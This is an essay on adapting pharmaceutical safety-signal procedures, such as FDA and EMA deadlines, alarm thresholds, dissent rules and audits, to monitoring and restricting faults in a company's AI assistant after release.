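A reviewer with the right powers will still lose days if nobody knows who should give her the file on the wrong doses or when she has to decide what to do about it. Drug regulators have published detailed procedures for this. The FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) makes a named person responsible for each stage. The employee who spots a signal generally has 45 days to decide whether it deserves a full evaluation. A safety lead then puts together a team, which has six months for an important risk and twelve for any other. A "signatory authority" makes the decision.

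A company could copy these roles, but not the deadlines or the choice of decider. A 45-day deadline would outlast an update that the company replaces every six weeks. For new drugs, the signatory authority is a manager in the office that approves them, and one person can sometimes spot the signal, lead the evaluation and decide. The imagined company might adapt the procedure like this:

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
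|---|---|---|
| Write the release conditions | Head of product, with the reviewing unit agreeing the alarms | Before approval |
| Collect signals | Monitoring analysts | Log each one the day it arrives |
| Sort them | Reviewer on duty | One working day, or one hour if someone could be badly hurt |
| Investigate | A reviewer named in the file | Three working days, with one extension of three |
| Decide | Head of the reviewing unit | One working day after the findings |
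| Act | Operations engineers | Four hours |
| Record the reasons | The reviewer who investigated | Two working days after the decision |
| Feed the result into the next approval | Head of product | Before she approves another update to the same product |

The deadlines are guesses based on the three days it takes to investigate a serious file. A company should change them once it knows how long its own investigations take.

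### Writing the release conditions

A release condition should be written so that someone who wasn't at the launch meeting can tell whether it has been broken. "Watch for memory problems" is too vague for that. For each harm, the head of product should write down what counts as a case, what rate the company will accept, how many conversations monitoring will check, how many cases set off an alarm, and what happens then. If she is assuming that parents will check a dose against the packet, she should write that down too, along with how the company will find out whether they do.

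A single confirmed case of the assistant confusing two people's health details is enough to reopen the approval. For other harms, the threshold has to be a rate. For example, if testers occasionally saw the assistant bring up something a user had asked it to forget, and the company accepted this in 1 conversation out of 100,000, reviewers would learn nothing new from a single case.

A review triggered by the number of users may never happen for a product that few people use. A 2007 US law required the FDA to summarise the side-effect reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. According to FDA (2024), many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, and the summaries mostly duplicated the agency's ordinary monitoring. Congress dropped the requirement. It seems more useful to monitor most closely just after release. Pink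 Sheet's *Postmarketing Safety* reports that an earlier FDA draft described weekly screening of reports on certain new drugs for their first three years.

### Setting an alarm

Suppose monitoring checks 100,000 conversations a day for the forgotten-details fault. At the accepted rate, it should find one case a day on average, but some days will have none and others three or four by chance. If cases occur independently and monitoring recognises all of them, the chance of finding five or more on an ordinary day is

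1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%.

If the true rate triples, the average rises to three a day, and the chance of five or more becomes

1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 9/2 + 27/6 + 81/24) ≈ 18%.

An alarm set at five cases would therefore take 1/0.18, or a little over five days, to sound on average. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Cases in a day that set off the alarm | Ordinary days with a false alarm | False alarms a year | Average wait if the true rate triples |
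|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 29 | 1.7 days |
| 4 | 1.9% | 7 | 2.8 days |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.3 | 5.4 days |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.2 | 12 days |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.03 | 30 days |

The company has ten million conversations a day and checks 1% of them, so each case it finds represents about 100. If the rate triples, about 200 extra users a day are affected. An alarm set at five cases found in a day would sound after around 1,100 extra users had been affected, compared with 350 for an alarm set at three. The lower threshold would cause about 28 more false alarms a year, which is 14 days of work if each takes an analyst half a day. That seems worthwhile for a fault that exposes private details, though perhaps not for one that only annoys people.

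False alarms are a bigger problem if the company watches for many harms at once. With 50 such alarms set at three cases, at least one would go off falsely on more than 98% of days, and analysts would soon stop taking them seriously. Setting all 50 at five cases would reduce that to about 17% of days.

Both assumptions behind these numbers can fail. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* (Valdiserra, Mores and colleagues, 2023) describes how Italy's medicines agency automatically flags a drug when at least three reports link it to the same reaction and such reports are disproportionately common for that drug. In December 2020 the leukaemia drug obinutuzumab met these criteria with four reports of a blood-clotting disorder, all from one specialist at a hospital in Rome. The EU's risk committee later accepted the disorder as a possible side effect, but if the specialist had been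 misreading a laboratory test, all four reports would have repeated the same mistake. Similarly, a popular post about how to make the assistant reveal forgotten details could produce twenty cases in an evening.

Imperfect detection is a bigger problem. If monitoring catches only half the cases, an alarm set at five takes about 54 days to detect that the rate has tripled, and by then the company will have replaced the update. An alarm set at three takes five days. Before relying on any threshold, the company therefore needs to measure how many cases its monitoring misses.

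A weekly count catches a modest rise more reliably than a daily count. At the accepted rate, the company expects seven cases a week, and a threshold of 14 would trigger a false alarm in about 1.3% of weeks. If the rate tripled, the weekly alarm would have a 96% chance of sounding after the first full week. The daily alarm at five would have a 76% chance of sounding within seven days, and it gives more false alarms. A company could still run both, because the daily alarm would catch a sudden surge, such as thirty cases on a Monday, without waiting for the week to end.

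### Who may change the threshold

Suppose monitoring finds five cases on the Tuesday after launch. The head of product argues that launch week is unusual and raises the threshold to six. The next week there are six cases, and she raises it to seven. Neither change looks outrageous, but together they increase the average time to detect a tripled rate from five days to thirty, while preventing only about one false alarm a year.

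She may believe her own argument. In the investment experiments, people who had made the original decision read the same reports more favourably than others did. If she chooses the threshold before launch, she doesn't yet know whether a threshold of five will embarrass her, so she has less reason to pick a convenient number.

A threshold may need to change later for legitimate reasons. If monitoring starts checking 200,000 conversations a day, the company should expect two cases a day, and an alarm set at five would go off falsely on 5% of days. The reviewing unit should make such changes, explain them in writing, and apply them only to future days. It also shouldn't be able to lower a threshold to justify a restriction it already wants. The same rules should apply to the definition of a case, because an approver who can't change the threshold could instead argue that two of the five cases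 don't count.

### Sorting and investigating

The reviewer on duty first checks whether somebody has already opened a file on the same fault. The FDA has its staff search a central database and add new evidence to the existing file, reopening it if it was closed. Without this check, eleven wrong doses could end up in eleven separate files, each with too little evidence to act on.

She then has to decide which files to review first. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers 172 signals that the EU's risk committee had assessed, 101 of which led to a change in a drug's official information. Changes followed 73% of the signals for which someone could suggest how the drug might cause the harm, and 39% of the others. Changes were also more common when the harm was serious, when the drug was no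 more than five years old, or when at least three kinds of evidence supported the signal. A disproportionate number of reports didn't help predict a change.

These criteria predict what the committee decided, not whether the drug was harmful. Its members may find a harm easier to believe if they can explain it. Still, the criteria carry over fairly well to AI. A reviewer could give priority to serious faults in new features, especially if she can reproduce them or they appear in both complaints and logs. She shouldn't insist on several kinds of evidence, because 43% of the signals that led to changes rested on individual case reports alone.

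Most files may never get past sorting. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), a study the FDA commissioned from the consulting firm, found that staff had closed most of the signals from the procedure's first year at this stage. One person at the FDA can make that decision, whereas a full evaluation always requires a team. A company should have a second reviewer reread some of the files closed during sorting.

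A full investigation can also end without an answer. The FDA classifies a risk as identified, refuted or indeterminate. If staff want to keep watching an indeterminate risk, they name someone to do it and estimate when more data will arrive. Valdiserra and colleagues write that Italian officials reopen rejected signals as new reports come in. The same approach would suit a suspicion that users are becoming dependent on the assistant, because a reviewer probably can't settle that in three days but shouldn't drop it.

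### Acting before the inquiry ends

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), which covers the monitoring of drug safety, allows for protective measures at any stage, so regulators don't always wait for a full assessment. Under the guideline, companies have three working days to notify regulators once they establish that a problem may need urgent action, and they should not overload this channel with less urgent reports.

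The ordinary process is much slower and can take about five months when the risk committee needs more data. A national regulator or a member of the committee has 30 days to confirm that a signal deserves the committee's attention. The company then usually has two months to supply the data, and the committee has 60 days to assess it, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026).

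In an emergency, an EU country can restrict a medicine on its own and keep the restriction in force until a final decision, but the European Medicines Agency expects it to explain its reasons by the next working day. This seems a good rule for the imagined company. The reviewer on duty, the night engineer or the head of product could switch off memory in health conversations immediately and explain why in a paragraph by the following day. The reviewing unit would then investigate on the ordinary timetable. If the reviewer can reproduce the wrong dose in an hour, switching memory off then, rather than after a three-day investigation, prevents nearly 600 wrong doses.

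The company should define an emergency more loosely than the FDA does, because a developer's restrictions are easy to lift. The FDA's definition requires that the problem has already caused deaths, that it could affect many patients, and that prompt action could prevent severe harm. The eleven wrong doses wouldn't qualify unless a child had died.

### Recording the decision and using it

The file should show when each step happened, what the reviewer found, what she decided and why. The European Medicines Agency asks drug companies and regulators to keep this kind of record for every safety signal. The reviewer needs to give reasons for leaving a feature running as much as for switching it off, because a decision to leave it running is easier to forget.

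The head of product and the training team receive the finding. Before the head of product approves the next memory update, she has to record what has changed, for example a new test in which parents ask about their children's medicine. If the fault remains, she has to accept it openly in the new approval or wait.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* has a simple rule for when an incident requires this sort of lesson. An error budget is the amount of failure a software team accepts over a period. If one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, a report on what went wrong, that includes at least one top-priority task to fix the cause. For the imagined company, a budget of 100 forgotten-details cases a day comes to 2,800 over four weeks, so an incident with more than 560 cases would require a postmortem. If the daily rate tripled, the extra cases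 would pass 560 in three days.

### Settling disagreements

The head of product may disagree with the reviewer's decision to switch memory off. In Google's example, disputes about the budget go to the chief technology officer, but at an AI developer that person may have launch targets too.

The FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the drug centre's current rules on disagreements, offers more protection to dissenters. Every decision has a named decision-maker. If that person disagrees with another office, they must explain why and give it time to appeal. A dissenter can put a signed statement in the official file, and nobody may alter or remove it. In the most serious cases, a panel reviews the dispute. One member comes from a list the dissenter can supply, and the panel should avoid including people who have already decided the matter.

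The head of the drug centre still helps decide whether to accept such a case, and makes the centre's final decision. The deadlines would also be long for software. The centre has five working days to accept the appeal, five to appoint the panel, 35 for the panel's work (which the head can shorten) and five for the decision. That adds up to ten weeks, and the procedure doesn't provide for restricting the drug in the meantime.

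An appeal also has to rely on evidence that the original decision-maker has seen. New evidence goes back to the decision-maker, and the FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new evidence. This is fair to the decision-maker, but a reviewer who keeps improving her analysis could have her appeal sent back each time. At the imagined company, new cases should go to both sides at once without resetting the deadline.

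The head of product there could have one working day to write her dissent, and an independent director could then have three more to decide. The restriction stays in force while he decides. If he misses the deadline, what happens next should depend on whether wrongly lifting the restriction would be worse than wrongly keeping it. A restriction imposed because of the wrong doses would continue until someone decides, while one imposed for a fault that merely annoys people would lapse after two weeks.

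Whatever the default is, someone benefits from delay. When a drug stays on sale by default, people who want no action benefit from every extra meeting. Similarly, a cautious reviewer can prolong a restriction that continues by default simply by answering slowly. The reviewer should therefore face the same deadlines, and the board should see a list of every case in which the default applied because time ran out.

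If the reviewer decides that the eleven wrong doses need no action, the analyst who found them should also be able to write a dissent and take it to the same director. The FDA's rules cover failures to act as well as actions.

### Measuring whether the unit is independent

Internal audit or an outside auditor should calculate the measures below, so that the unit doesn't grade itself.

The share of reviews that the unit starts itself is a rough sign of whether it controls its own work. At the FDA's safety office, the figure was once 7%. A unit can raise its share by opening reviews of trivial faults or splitting one question into five reviews, so counting reviewers' hours is better than counting reviews. A falling share can be a good sign if the head of product has started bringing more of her own problems to the unit.

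The measured time from signal to action depends on when counting starts. Eastern Research Group found that some FDA staff delayed opening a file to get more time for preliminary work, which made the recorded times too short. An auditor should count from the first complaint in the raw logs. Even then, much of the delay may come before that complaint. The EU changed the official information on obinutuzumab 14 months after Italy raised the alarm, but at least one of the four patients had suffered the reaction in January 2018, almost three years before the alarm.

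The average time to close a file can hide the worst delays. If a unit closes eight files in four days each and leaves two open for 90 days, the average for closed files is still four days, so the auditor should list the oldest open files. The auditor should also check how many restrictions the unit later lifted, because a reviewer can act quickly by investigating little.

Reviewers may recommend only what they expect the head of product to accept, so a low number of refused recommendations isn't necessarily a sign of respect for the unit. The FDA's rules seek "alignment", which means a reviewer can support a decision while still thinking it is wrong. Comparing first drafts with final recommendations would reveal some of what reviewers held back. The written reasons for refusals matter more than their number. If "not enough evidence" appears every time, either the reviewers are careless or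 they can't get the logs.

High staff turnover can show that reviewers have given up or that someone is pushing them out. The unit also loses knowledge when they leave. Eastern Research Group reports that departures from the FDA centre that handles vaccines and other biological products left gaps in product knowledge that were hard to fill quickly. But planned rotation also raises turnover, and very low turnover may mean that reviewers have become comfortable with the people they check. Where reviewers go next is more revealing, because if most of them move to the product division, the remaining reviewers will notice.

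Harms found by outsiders can be among the most useful measures of whether the review works. Suppose that over a year journalists, regulators and researchers find 20 faults, and the unit had independently found ten of them. That suggests the unit finds about half of all faults. If it found 40 altogether, the true total would be about 80. Somebody knows about 50 of those, and nobody has found the other 30. The estimate will be too low if some faults are more conspicuous, because both groups will tend to find those. It will also mislead if the unit claims it already knew about a fault that it learned of from the press, so auditors should check the dates in the log.

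Outside discoveries could also fall because reporters have lost interest, or because the company has made the assistant harder for researchers to test.

Planted test signals avoid some of these problems because the auditor knows the right answer. She might put 20 invented cases of the forgotten-details fault among the conversations that monitoring checks. If analysts find 18, the detection rate is 90%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. The company can use the result to correct its alarm thresholds. A test complaint sent to customer support would also check the handovers. The auditor should stop each test before anyone restricts the product for real users.

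Staff may learn to recognise planted cases, or a friendly auditor may warn them. Auditors also tend to invent cases involving harms they already know about. Eastern Research Group instead gathered real safety signals from the FDA's internal sources and checked whether staff had opened a file on each one that met the criteria. Staff had done so for nearly all of them. A company could do the same with old complaints, though this wouldn't reveal harms that nobody complained about.

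Some signs of failure are visible without any calculation. For example, reviewers may learn about a launch from the company's announcement, or every investigation may get an extension. Other signs are that emergency restrictions always end the day before a product event, or that the same release condition has been relaxed three times and nobody can say who agreed to it.

At the company of 60 people, most of the percentages would mean little. It has one full-time reviewer, so her resignation would put turnover at 100%, and one disputed file could double the refusal rate. An outside auditor would probably learn more by reading ten closed files in full, starting with those in which the reviewer decided to do nothing.
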